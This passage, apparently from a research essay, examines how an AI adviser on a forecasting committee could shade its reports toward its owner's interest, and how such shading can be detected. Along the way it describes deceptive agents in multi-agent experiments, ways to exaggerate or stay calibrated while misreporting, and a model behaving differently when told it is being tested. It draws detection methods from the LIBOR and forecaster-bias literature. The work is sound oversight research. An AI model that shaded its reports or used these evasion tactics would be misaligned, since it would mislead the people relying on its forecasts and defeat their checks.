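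Panel members may also consult a second AI. When Liu and Sinchaisri displayed two AI forecasts, participants gave a weight of 0.35 to their own number, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the personal assistant. Suppose the human whose own forecast is 24 uses these weights, and her personal assistant forecasts 20. The panel's AI would have to report 43 to bring her to 30. If she didn't consult the assistant, a report of 36 would be enough. The AI has to choose one number without information about whether she consulted the assistant, so a second opinion makes its influence less precise but doesn't remove it.

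### People facing several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people in Japan to make yes-or-no predictions about real cases with known outcomes. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see a partner again. In the main study, participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple statistical models, each correct on exactly 70 percent of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

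Participants were right 64 percent of the time before any advice. Three AIs helped slightly more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, final accuracy was 70.6 percent with one AI and 73.7 percent with three. Five AIs did not improve accuracy significantly more than one. These results for panels of three show that agreement among the AIs mattered more than their number.

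| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the majority's answer, all three AIs agreed | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer, one AI dissented | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, all three agreed | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, one dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people far more willing to stand by a correct answer. Part of the difference may come from the cases, since the AIs didn't agree at random. Even so, three copies of one model on a committee would be especially persuasive because they would rarely disagree, even though their agreement would be weak evidence.

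People and AIs can also influence one another over many rounds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, formed groups of 24 from people and language-model agents, with 127 people overall. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs independently described the same abstract shape and earned more when their descriptions were more similar. Nobody knew which partners were AIs.

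With three agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8 percent more alike than in an all-human group, and the agents appeared to adapt to the people. With eight agents, the descriptions were 23 percent less alike. With eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards the people's. With 18 agents, the group converged again, but on the agents' kind of description. People were generally less willing to adopt wording from a partner they thought was an AI, except in the group with 18 agents.

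In a variation with eight agents, the researchers told the agents to stick to their own wording. The group agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. An AI that never revises its forecast during a discussion might gain influence in the same way.

These results are only suggestive for forecasting. The game had no right answer and paid people to agree. There was only one group for each share of agents, and the last group had only six people. One AI on the nine-member port panel makes up 11 percent of the members, close to the share in the group where the agents seemed to adapt. Three copies among eleven members make up 27 percent, not far below the 33 percent at which people adapted more than the agents did.

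### When the other members are models

Experiments that use only language models show larger effects, in part because researchers can instruct some of the agents to deceive. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which characters move an object. No agent's part included every move, but together the parts contained enough information to work out where the object ended up. The experiment compared a version in which all five agents were honest with one in which an agent whose part included the final move gave a false account of it.

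The researchers ran 120 stories in both versions with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. They counted the votes of the four agents other than the deceiver. A majority chose the right place in 72.5 percent of the honest runs and 14.2 percent of the runs with a deceiver. In roughly half of the failed runs with a deceiver, a majority chose the wrong place the deceiver had promoted. In the rest, the agents did not agree on any place.

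The agents voted privately after reading the first testimonies and again after each of three rounds of discussion. About 85 percent of the final gap was already present at the first vote. With GPT-5.5, the researchers also removed the deceiver after it had testified. The others then found the right place in only 37 of 120 stories, compared with 93 when that agent left without testifying. Similarly, barring an AI from a committee's discussion and final vote may achieve little if the AI has already briefed the members.

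Adding three observers with no first-hand evidence to the discussion cut majorities for the wrong place by 90 percent. But it didn't produce more correct majorities, because the observers mostly turned wrong answers into uncertainty. That could still be worthwhile for a committee about to make an expensive decision.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a single model that reads the answers of five others and then decides. This setup resembles a committee that asks a chatbot to sum up its members' views. The researchers told some of the five models to argue for a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult science, mathematics and engineering questions fell as follows:

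| Advisers arguing for a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |

A single adversary had little effect here, but a longer argument could make it more effective. When the adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points on questions whose text contained the answer. More capable adversaries were also generally more persuasive. The deciding models are old by now, but o4-mini, a newer model that reasons before answering, also did much worse once three of the five advisers were adversaries.

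The questions in both experiments had definite answers that the honest members could in principle have defended. The port question has no answer yet, so panel members have less basis for resisting a false report. But the deceivers in the experiments were told to promote an outright falsehood, and reporting a forecast of 45 instead of 30 is a much smaller lie. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a forecasting panel.

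### One adviser behind many forecasts

An honest AI can also make a panel's forecast worse if everyone consults it, even though each forecaster may benefit from doing so. Spiro calls AI assistance a new form of social influence, in which many forecasters privately consult the same authoritative source.

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, explains why an AI's forecast ends up with too much weight in the experts' average. The forecast is valuable to each expert, so each gives it substantial weight.

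Suppose the AI and eight humans make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. A human who wants the best forecast for herself should average her number with the AI's (w = 0.5), which halves her error variance. If all eight do this, the AI's number has half the weight in their average.

The errors of any two of these humans are then also correlated. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for forecasters who share part of their evidence. In this case, it gives a correlation of w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

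| w | Error variance of one human | Correlation between two humans' errors | Error variance of the eight humans' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.120 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.205 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.281 |

At w = 0.5, every human is twice as accurate as before by this measure, but their average is less than half as accurate. The best w for the average is 1/9, which makes the AI's forecast one of nine with equal weight. Any w above 2/9 leaves the average worse than if nobody had consulted the AI. A higher w would be justified if the humans already shared some errors, as real experts do, or if the AI were better than most of them, as a specialist AI may be.

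The problem may not be visible in the final reports. Douven points out that weakly correlated errors make a crowd accurate, and that these are different from a wide spread of estimates. At w = 0.4, the port panel's human reports would still span 18.6 points, down from 31, and the committee could easily mistake that spread for healthy disagreement.

The INSEAD paper's solution is to collect the experts' forecasts before and after they see the AI's forecast, then shift the second average towards or away from the first. In three laboratory experiments, this adjusted average was at least as accurate as the crowd with the AI's help, the crowd without it, and the AI alone.

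In the port example, the humans average 23.25 at first and 35.4 after seeing the AI's report of 84, with w = 0.2. To give the AI the weight of one member in nine, the committee keeps only (1/9) / 0.2, or five ninths, of this shift, which gives 30.0. The mean rule gives the same figure when the AI reports 84 and the humans never see it. The correction removes the AI's extra influence over the other members but leaves the influence of its own report, so it doesn't stop the AI from shading.

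### What honest advice adds

Keeping humans and AIs apart prevents them from learning from one another. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had three language models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The researchers took the median forecast in each round. When three different models worked from the same information, the exchange reduced log loss, a penalty based on the logarithmic score, by about 4 percent, but it did not help three copies of one model.

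Li, Tao and colleagues found a larger benefit when the members had different evidence. They gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini some shared documents and some private ones for each of 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

| What the agents exchanged | Average squared error of the group forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.206 |
| Forecasts only | 0.211 |
| Forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
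| Forecasts and reasons, but everyone had the same documents | 0.193 |

Exchanging forecasts without reasons did not improve the group's forecast, so almost all the benefit came from the reasons. Another round of discussion raised the error to 0.196. If people behave similarly, a panel needs to see the AI's evidence much more than its forecast, and doesn't need to discuss it for long. However, the experiment did not test exchanging reasons without forecasts.

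Their best results also depended on a rule that gives more weight to forecasts further from 50 percent. This works when only a well-informed agent makes an extreme forecast. But an AI that exaggerated its forecast would gain influence under this rule, because its number would be more extreme and would also get more weight.

### Which forecasts to collect first

The strongest protection is to pool only the forecasts that members make before seeing the AI's. The eight humans submit sealed forecasts, the AI's is added as the ninth, and the median is 24 whether the AI reports 30 or 84. But the pooled forecast then leaves out anything the members learn afterwards. If the AI has found the union's announcement of a strike, the forecast stays at 24 even after all eight humans have read the announcement and changed their minds.

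The committee can instead collect sealed forecasts first, show the AI's number, and pool the revised forecasts. This keeps what the members learn, but by itself it doesn't limit the AI's influence. Because the first forecasts are on record, the committee can measure how far each member moved and apply a correction like INSEAD's. But the correction shrinks every move by the same proportion, including moves made for good reasons. To apply it, the committee must also judge how much weight the AI deserves.

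A third possibility is to show the members the AI's evidence but hide its forecast until they have reported. A member can check a news story, which she can't do with a bare 84. The drawback is that the members must report without the AI's judgment of the evidence as a whole, which may be as good as that of the best human forecasters. The AI's sealed report still counts, but only as one of nine. The AI can also choose which evidence to show. An insurer's AI could list only true items and still mislead the members, by including every angry statement from the union and leaving out the progress in the talks.

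When the AI's owner has a stake in the result, pooling the panel's first forecasts seems the safest default. The committee could also collect a second round after members have seen the evidence. If the two medians differ by more than a few points, it could ask those who moved which fact changed their minds, and adopt the second median only if that fact is verified. When nobody has an obvious stake and the AI has a good record, letting people revise is probably worth the risk.

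All three procedures fail if the members have already asked the same AI at home. A committee can't easily prevent that, but small obstacles reduce how often people consult an AI. Liu and Sinchaisri's participants obtained the personal assistant's forecast in 51 percent of rounds when they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see it, and in 20 percent when they had to type ten characters within eight seconds. Over all the rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the forecast and three always did. A committee could therefore ask its members to forecast on the spot, before they can look anything up, and to declare which AI systems they have already consulted about the question.

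## Detecting shading from the record of forecasts

A committee that has used the same AI for a few years has a record of its forecasts and knows how most of the questions turned out. If the AI keeps reporting 40 percent for events that it correctly believes have a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them will happen, and the committee will eventually be able to detect the gap. How soon depends on how much the AI shades its forecasts, how often it does so, and whether the committee knows which way the AI's owner would like each forecast to go.

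### How many questions a calibration test needs

The simplest test is to group the questions on which the AI reported about the same probability and count how many of the events happened. Suppose the AI's belief p is correct, but the AI reports p + d each time. Over n independent questions, the share of events that happen has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n).

The committee wants an honest AI to fail the test only 5 percent of the time, so it raises the alarm only if the share is at least 1.645 standard errors below the reported number. To catch a shading AI 80 percent of the time, the gap has to be 0.842 standard errors wider still. Setting d equal to the total of 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives

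n = 6.18 × p(1 − p) / d²

For an AI that believes 30 percent, the formula gives these sample sizes.

| Report (%) | Shading (points) | Shift in the mean of nine reports (points) | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 0.2 | 3,240 |
| 35 | 5 | 0.6 | 520 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.1 | 130 |
| 48 | 18 | 2.0 | 40 |
| 84 | 54 | 6.0 | 5 |

Halving the shading quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. A committee that settled 20 such questions a year would need 26 years to detect shading of five points. But it would almost immediately detect an AI that reported 84 percent whenever it believed 30 percent. The committee could flag the AI if at most two of five events that the AI put at 84 percent happened. An honest AI would fail this test about 3 percent of the time, and the shading AI about five times in six.

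The figures are slightly low, since a more exact formula adds roughly 5 to 10 percent to the middle rows. They also apply only if the questions are independent. If ten of the questions concern ports in the same union dispute, the committee may learn little more from all ten outcomes than from one.

### Honest failures and dishonest passes

An AI can fail this test without shading its forecasts. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration. A failed test is therefore a good reason to correct an AI's forecasts but weak evidence that the AI is shading them.

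An AI can also pass a calibration test while misreporting. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert whose client follows her forecasts as long as they stay calibrated. In its example, each day has an 80 percent chance of the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. Over ten days, a forecaster who says 100 and 0 fails the test, but one who says only 60 and 40, mixing the two kinds of day in the right proportions, passes. In the long run, an expert who knows the true chances can pass with any forecasts that merge high and low ones in this way, but not with exaggerated ones.

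Merging different probabilities into one forecast can be profitable. Suppose a committee relies on an insurer's AI and buys strike insurance for any port with a forecast chance of closing of 25 percent or more. Half the ports it asks about have a 15 percent chance of closing and half have a 35 percent chance. If the AI reports 25 percent for all of them, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because a quarter of the ports close, but the committee buys twice as much insurance as it would have on honest advice.

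The committee can catch this by grouping the questions according to what its human members thought. If the humans can tell the two kinds of port apart, 35 percent of the ports they considered riskier will close, compared with 15 percent of the others, even though the AI gave them all the same number. About 110 questions are enough to detect that difference with the same error rates as before. Without such a comparison, calibration proves very little. Jain and Perchet point out that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can stay calibrated in the long run by choosing each forecast based on earlier outcomes.

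### Errors that follow the stake

An AI whose owner cares about only a few questions has no reason to shade the rest. Suppose it adds ten points to a belief of 30 on one question in ten and reports the rest honestly. Its average bias is then one point, and the calibration test would need about 13,000 questions to detect it.

If the committee knows which questions matter to the owner, it can compare the AI's average error on those with its average error on the others. This test needs about 1,440 questions, including 144 that matter to the owner. The comparison also cancels any error that is the same on all questions, so an AI whose forecasts are always five points too high isn't flagged for shading.

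Knowing whether the owner gains from a high or low forecast on each question helps even more. An owner who trades in shipping contracts might want a high forecast on half the questions and a low one on the other half. If the AI shades by ten points each way, its average bias is zero, so the committee can't detect the shading from that average, however many questions it has. But the committee can count each error as positive if it favours the owner and negative if it doesn't. An honest AI's errors then average about zero, while the shading AI's average ten points, a difference the committee could detect with about 130 questions.

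The 2016 Brexit referendum allowed a test of this kind with human forecasters. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) uses a monthly British Treasury survey that names its forecasters. It compares banks and other financial institutions, which stood to lose if Britain left the EU, with forecasters who had less at stake. Before the vote, when the survey's forecasts assumed that Britain would stay, the two groups gave similar figures for growth in 2017. In the first survey after the vote, the financial institutions' forecasts were 0.73 percentage points lower than the others'. The gap had almost disappeared by the end of the year.

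Two further comparisons make honest pessimism a less likely explanation. Financial institutions that newspapers had quoted more often before the campaign, and that therefore had more influence on voters, were more pessimistic by about another 0.4 points. Financial institutions had also not been unusually pessimistic after the attacks of September 2001, France's rejection of the EU constitution in 2005 or the start of the 2008 financial crisis, when they had no British vote to influence.

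The weakness of this evidence is that the survey recorded what each forecaster expected from a Leave vote only after the vote, when forecasts could no longer influence it. Bizzotto and colleagues argue that forecasters would have stuck to their earlier numbers for a while to avoid looking dishonest. In a separate anonymous survey, the average forecast for a Leave outcome was the same just before and just after the vote, which supports their argument. Still, bank economists may have sincerely expected worse because they saw the damage to finance up close.

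Errors can favor an interest without any intention to mislead. Lakdawala (2025), in *Even professional economists can’t escape political bias*, reports that in nearly 40 years of forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey, Republican-leaning economists predicted stronger growth under Republican presidents than Democratic-leaning economists did. The Republican-leaning economists' forecasts were less accurate as a result, though they may well have believed them. An AI trained mostly on an insurer's claims files could likewise overestimate strikes in good faith. The committee would have reason to give such an AI less weight on strike questions, whether or not it was shading its forecasts.

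### Reports that gather at the cut-off

The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle devised a test for shading in LIBOR, a benchmark for bank borrowing rates, that doesn't require knowing the banks' true rates or their trading positions. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle 2014) describes the test, which relies on LIBOR having been a trimmed mean.

Take a bank on the 16-bank dollar panel that wants a lower rate. As long as its quote is among the middle eight that make up the average, lowering it by one basis point lowers the rate by an eighth of a basis point. Once its quote is below the fourth-lowest of the other 15, the rule drops it, and going lower changes nothing. But every step away from its true cost makes the lie easier to spot. In the model, the bank's best quote is

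quote = true cost + (v / 8δ) × G

where v is what the bank gains for each unit the rate rises (negative if it wants a low rate), δ measures how quickly the expected penalty grows with the size of the lie, and G is the probability that the quote counts towards the average.

Suppose the bank's true cost is 5.00 percent and its incentives would lead it to quote 4.95. If the fourth-lowest of the other quotes is 4.97, the bank quotes 4.97 instead. Quotes from banks like this should therefore cluster at the cut-off and be scarce just beyond it. A bank that lowers its quote only to look healthy has no reason to stop at that rank, so the pattern points to trading positions as the motive.

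Some honest quotes will be near the cut-off because the banks have similar costs, so the test needs an estimate of what honest quotes would look like. Snider and Youle fitted a statistical model that predicts each bank's quote from the panel's recent quotes. The model lets similar banks have similar costs over the long run, but it doesn't let a bank's cost follow that of whichever bank is in fourth place that day, since there is no reason to expect a bank's true cost to do so. They then compared the share of actual quotes that were up to one basis point below the cut-off with the share of predicted quotes in that range.

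| Period, three-month dollar LIBOR | Actual quotes just below the cut-off | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to July 2007 | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| August 2007 to August 2008 | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| September 2008 to January 2009 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| February to September 2009 | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| October 2009 to January 2011 | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| All periods | 7.1% | 10.5% |

Many of the missing quotes appeared just above the cut-off instead. The shortfall is statistically significant in every period except the last, where it becomes significant if the test uses a narrower or wider band. The predictions are based on quotes that may themselves have been false, so the test is probably too lenient.

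The test is much less reliable for judging a single bank. In Youle's simulations, it flagged an honest bank in 10 to 29 percent of samples, though it should have done so in only 5 percent. When an honest bank's quote is at the cut-off, the manipulators move their quotes next to it, so the honest bank looks as suspicious as they do. The test caught a manipulator in 29 to 60 percent of samples according to the table of results, but the accompanying text gives much higher rates for some cases.

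The test can also miss manipulators who don't fear detection. In messages that regulators obtained from Barclays, traders asked for quotes extreme enough to be "kicked out" of the average. A bank that complied would have submitted quotes past the cut-off, filling the gap that the test looks for.

An AI on a forecasting panel could leave a similar trace if it knew the other reports. If the committee dropped the highest and lowest reports and the AI matched the highest human report on question after question, that would be hard to explain as honest reporting. If the committee used the median, it would look for AI reports that match one of the two middle human reports. A plain mean has no such cut-off, but the committee can look for bunching at a decision threshold instead. If it buys insurance at 25 percent, it can check whether the mean lands just above 25 percent unusually often, and whether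 it would have done so without the AI. An AI that can't see the other reports can't aim this precisely, so the bunching test is least useful where the committee has already taken the best precaution, hiding those reports from the AI.

### How far LIBOR was from the truth

Detecting false quotes is easier than working out what the rate should have been. Bonaldi (2023), in *Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting*, estimates a minimum for the gap from the quotes alone. He assumes that the banks on the dollar panel had the same average borrowing cost over periods of several months, so he treats a persistent difference between two banks' quotes as misreporting. He attributes part of this to a bank's stake in the rate and the rest to its wish to look creditworthy.

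Bonaldi concludes that honest quotes would have produced a rate at least 25 basis points higher, on average, at the worst of the 2007–2008 crisis. In his detailed results, the average gap for mid-September to December 2008 is slightly lower, at 22 basis points, with a peak of 30. For the two years before September 2007, the estimated gap is only 0.6 basis points. Since one bank could typically move the dollar rate by about half a basis point, a gap of 25 basis points means much of the panel was understating its costs at once.

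The estimate is a minimum because the model can only compare banks with one another, so it assumes that the bank with the weakest wish to look creditworthy had none. In late 2007 that bank was Barclays. Yet according to the regulators' findings that Youle quotes, Barclays staff agreed one day that November to submit 5.30 percent for one loan length when they thought 5.50 was right. A committee would face the same difficulty with three copies of an AI that all lean the same way, because comparing them with one another would not reveal the lean they share.

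The assumption of equal average costs is questionable because lenders charged weak banks more during the crisis. Without it, Bonaldi still concluded that looking creditworthy was the main motive, but the model no longer gives a minimum for the gap. It is somewhat reassuring that on most days after June 2008, his estimate was between two outside measures of what banks were paying.

The estimated size of the distortion also depends on which motives the model includes. Youle's estimate of eight basis points after the crisis began allowed for the banks' trading positions but didn't try to measure how far they understated their costs to look sound. When Bonaldi removed the wish to look creditworthy from his model, his estimated gap shrank to a similar size. A committee that assumed the wrong motive could detect shading correctly and still badly misjudge how much it mattered.

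### Forecasters who want to stand out

Professional forecasters compete for attention, and they get more of it for being right when everyone else is wrong than for being right when others are too. In *Biased Surveys*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) tested whether this competition affects what forecasters report. If it does, each forecaster's reports should give too little weight to information that everyone has and too much to her own.

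One study used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 people predict American growth, inflation and similar figures every quarter. Each forecaster can see the previous survey's average before submitting a new forecast. If she gives that average the right weight, the gap between it and her own previous forecast shouldn't predict her next error. The gap did predict errors in all 15 series, because forecasters gave the average too little weight. For forecasts of real GDP growth three quarters ahead, when the average had been one point above a forecaster's own number, growth was on average 0.57 points higher than her next forecast, after controlling for how much she had revised it.

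Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years and so bring no publicity. Both patterns were largely absent, except for government spending and, for shared information, consumer prices. The journal version, *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026), keeps the conclusion that strategic incentives bias the surveys.

Overconfidence could produce much the same record. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) fit the survey data well with a model in which forecasters report honestly but underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. They don't rule out strategic motives, and the Federal Reserve comparison favours a strategic explanation. But the Fed's staff work as a team, which might remove overconfidence as well as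 the wish to impress.

A bias is stronger evidence of shading if it changes with the incentive. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that stock analysts also put too much weight on their own information when forecasting company earnings. They did so more when their forecast was more favourable than the consensus, and when misweighting benefited them more or harmed them less. Overconfidence alone wouldn't obviously vary this way.

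Shading of this kind can even help the group. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that it made the survey's average 30 to 100 percent more precise than an average of the forecasters' true beliefs would have been. The errors in each forecaster's own information largely cancel in the average, while the useful part remains. A committee that detects shading therefore still has to check whether the shading made the group's forecast worse.

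### Why outliers are weak evidence

An AI's forecast may be far from everyone else's because the AI is exaggerating, or because it has read the union's strike announcement before anyone else. Suppose that over 200 questions the AI has decisive news on 20 and exaggerates wildly on ten others. An alarm that flags every report far outside the human range will go off 30 times, and 20 of those will be false alarms on the questions where the committee most needed to listen to the AI.

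Unusual forecasts often contain information. Félix, Kräussl and Stork found in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises* that when forecasts of American economic data were lopsided, possibly because a few forecasters had made bold predictions, the lopsidedness helped to predict how the data would differ from expectations. An outlier alarm would also miss an AI that shades its forecasts but keeps them within the range of the human ones, as it can when the group forecast is a trimmed mean.

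Over time, the committee can use outcomes to tell the two kinds of outlier apart. For each question, it records how far above or below the human average the AI's report and the outcome were, then fits a line predicting the outcome's difference from the report's. If the AI's departures reflect good information, the slope should be close to 1. An AI that exaggerates to bring the mean of nine reports to its own belief, as the one that reported 84 did, gives a report nine times as far from the human average as its belief is. The slope would be about one ninth, or slightly more where the ends of the scale limit the exaggeration. An honest but overconfident AI would also have a slope below 1, so the committee should check whether the slope is lower on questions where the AI knows its report will count.

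### Proving a single misreport

None of these tests can prove that a particular forecast was shaded. If the AI puts an event at 45 percent, either outcome fits a belief of 30 percent nearly as well. Eisl and colleagues similarly considered it close to impossible to detect LIBOR manipulation on an individual day. A bank's quote could be unusual because lenders doubted its credit, because it was short of cash or because it was lying, and the quotes alone don't distinguish these. Unusual quotes were also common, since most banks on the dollar panel were inside the middle group only about half the time and regularly switched between being too high and too low for it.

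This is consistent with Snider and Youle, who pooled the quotes of 16 banks over about a thousand trading days and acknowledge that their method can't easily pick out suspicious days. Investigators built their cases on emails, instant messages and phone calls instead. The British regulator also checked about 100 written requests from Barclays traders against the bank's quotes, and found that the quotes were consistent with the requests about 70 percent of the time. That figure would be more informative if we also knew how often the quotes suited the traders on days when they hadn't asked. Even so, the regulator knew from the messages which days to examine and whether to look for high or low quotes. For an AI, the nearest equivalent to those messages is the instructions its owner has given it.

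Eisl and colleagues also recommend a central database of actual loans that regulators could use to check the quotes. A forecasting panel has only outcomes to check forecasts against, and these arrive late and one at a time.

### What a panel should record

The stronger tests all depend on information that a committee can't easily reconstruct later. If the AI reports 45 on the port question and the committee uses the mean, part of the record might look like this.

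| Member | Report | Mean without this member | Effect on the mean | Interest declared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | 23.3 | +2.4 | Owner sells strike insurance, gains from a high forecast |
| Human | 41 | 23.8 | +1.9 | None |
| Human | 10 | 27.6 | −2.0 | Advises the port operator, gains from a low forecast |

The committee should keep every report, including those a member later revised, and record when the member made it and which other forecasts the member had seen. Timing matters because an out-of-date report can look like a false one. BSE Focus' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* describes a model in which forecasters change their published number only when their belief has moved far enough to justify the effort. An AI that last searched the news a week ago may likewise submit a number it would change if it searched again.

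The effect of a report is the difference between the aggregate with and without it. The committee can calculate this before the outcome is known, and it shows where a misreport would have mattered. If an AI's reports moved the aggregate in its owner's favor on 15 of 20 questions, the committee would have reason to look closer, since 15 or more would occur only about 2 percent of the time if each direction were equally likely. This wouldn't prove misreporting, because an insurer's AI might sincerely and even correctly expect more strikes than the humans do.

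Members should declare their interests before they forecast, because anyone who looks for a motive afterwards can usually find one that fits the errors. The committee should also record the questions in which a member has no stake, since the member's errors on those questions provide the baseline for comparison.

Publishing the record with names would let outsiders run the same tests, but publishing it immediately gives members a reason to worry about how their numbers look. LIBOR's administrators faced this choice after the scandal, and according to Bonaldi, they have published each bank's quotes three months late since April 2013. Youle considers a delay a sensible compromise, because permanent anonymity would have made it safer for banks to shade their quotes for profit, while immediate publication would have made it easier for them to coordinate.

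## Detecting shading by questioning the AI

Tests that rely on a record of forecasts can take years, because the record grows by only one report per question. Questioning the AI is faster. A committee can ask the AI the port question a hundred times in an afternoon, each time in a new session with no memory of the others, and change one sentence between runs. A human expert would remember the earlier answers and soon guess the purpose. The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes, so the committee should use one version of the AI and give it a fixed set of news articles instead of letting it search each time.

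### Changing what the report will achieve

Suppose the AI's forecasts for the port vary from run to run with a standard deviation of five points. The committee asks n times in neutral terms, and n times with a note that it will average the AI's number with the humans'. With the same error rates as in the calibration test, detecting shading of d points takes

n = 2 × 6.18 × 5² / d²

runs of each kind. That comes to 13 runs for shading of five points and 78 for shading of two, whereas the calibration test needed 520 and 3,240 resolved questions.

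If the committee also varies the pooling rule, the AI's answers can suggest a motive. The next table shows the best report for an AI whose true forecast is 30 and who knows the eight human forecasts. The report is an honest 30 wherever misreporting would gain the AI nothing.

| What the AI wants | Told that nothing depends on its report | Told the mean rule | Told the median rule |
|---|---|---|---|
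| To report its belief | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| An aggregate of 30 | 30 | 84 | 30 |
| The highest possible aggregate | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| The lowest possible aggregate | 30 | 0 | 20 or less |

A real AI would probably stop well short of reporting 0 or 100. But an AI that honestly overestimates strikes gives the same wrong number in every column, so a forecast that rises under the mean and drops back under the median is hard to explain as an error.

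Mentioning a reward may also change how the AI works on the question, as it seems to have done in *The Confidence Game*. The committee can allow for this by asking the question with opposite rewards. Suppose the AI answers 30 when no reward is mentioned, 41 when a high forecast would earn it a bonus, and 27 when a low one would. The last two average 34, so mentioning a bonus raised the forecast by four points regardless of which forecast it rewarded. The direction of the incentive then moved the forecast seven points up or down from 34. Repeating the neutral question, as Zhou and colleagues did, shows how much the answer varies when no reward is mentioned.

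No published test of this kind uses a pooled forecast, but a small experiment on a recent model shows what the method can reveal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. One version of the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without that line and 7 percent with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. Still, detecting the line's effect required running both versions of the prompt.

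The method's main weakness is that it detects only a stake that differs between the prompts. If an insurer has told its AI to lean high on every strike question, the AI may report 45 in all of them and pass. The committee could then put the same question and articles to the underlying model, bought directly from its developer. A difference between the two answers would show that the insurer's additions affect the forecast, but not that they are dishonest, since they might include years of genuine claims data.

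### Contradictions between related forecasts

Suppose a strike can close the port only if the union first votes for it. The AI gives a 60 percent chance that the union votes to strike, and a 50 percent chance that such a vote leads to a closure. Multiplying the two gives 30 percent, so if the AI reports 45 percent for the closure, it contradicts its other answers. An AI that shades only the number the committee will pool may contradict itself in this way, and its other answers may indicate what it believes.

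Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. Others reword a question or link conditional forecasts, as in the example of the vote.

They measure a contradiction by the profit that someone could be certain of making by betting against the forecaster. If the AI gives the port a 45 percent chance of closing and a 70 percent chance of staying open, a gambler could sell it a $1 bet on each outcome for a total of $1.15 and would owe exactly $1 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues assume that prices move as the gambler trades, which makes the certain profit smaller. For forecasts p and q of an event and its opposite, it is

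−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This gives 0.024 for the port. They count any result of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 50 and 60 percent would produce roughly 0.01.

Honest forecasters often fail consistency checks. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58 percent of the checks that compared its forecasts for opposite outcomes and 56 percent of those that only reworded the question, though nobody had given it a reason to lie. Newer models are probably more consistent, but one contradiction is still weak evidence of shading. The evidence would be stronger if the contradictions were concentrated on questions where the AI's owner has a stake, and if the answer used in the group forecast was nearly always the one that favored the owner.

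Consistency seems to be a better guide to skill. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, failures on one check of conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with squared forecasting error on the platform questions, and at 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the result depends greatly on the check used. Some of the stronger correlations may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

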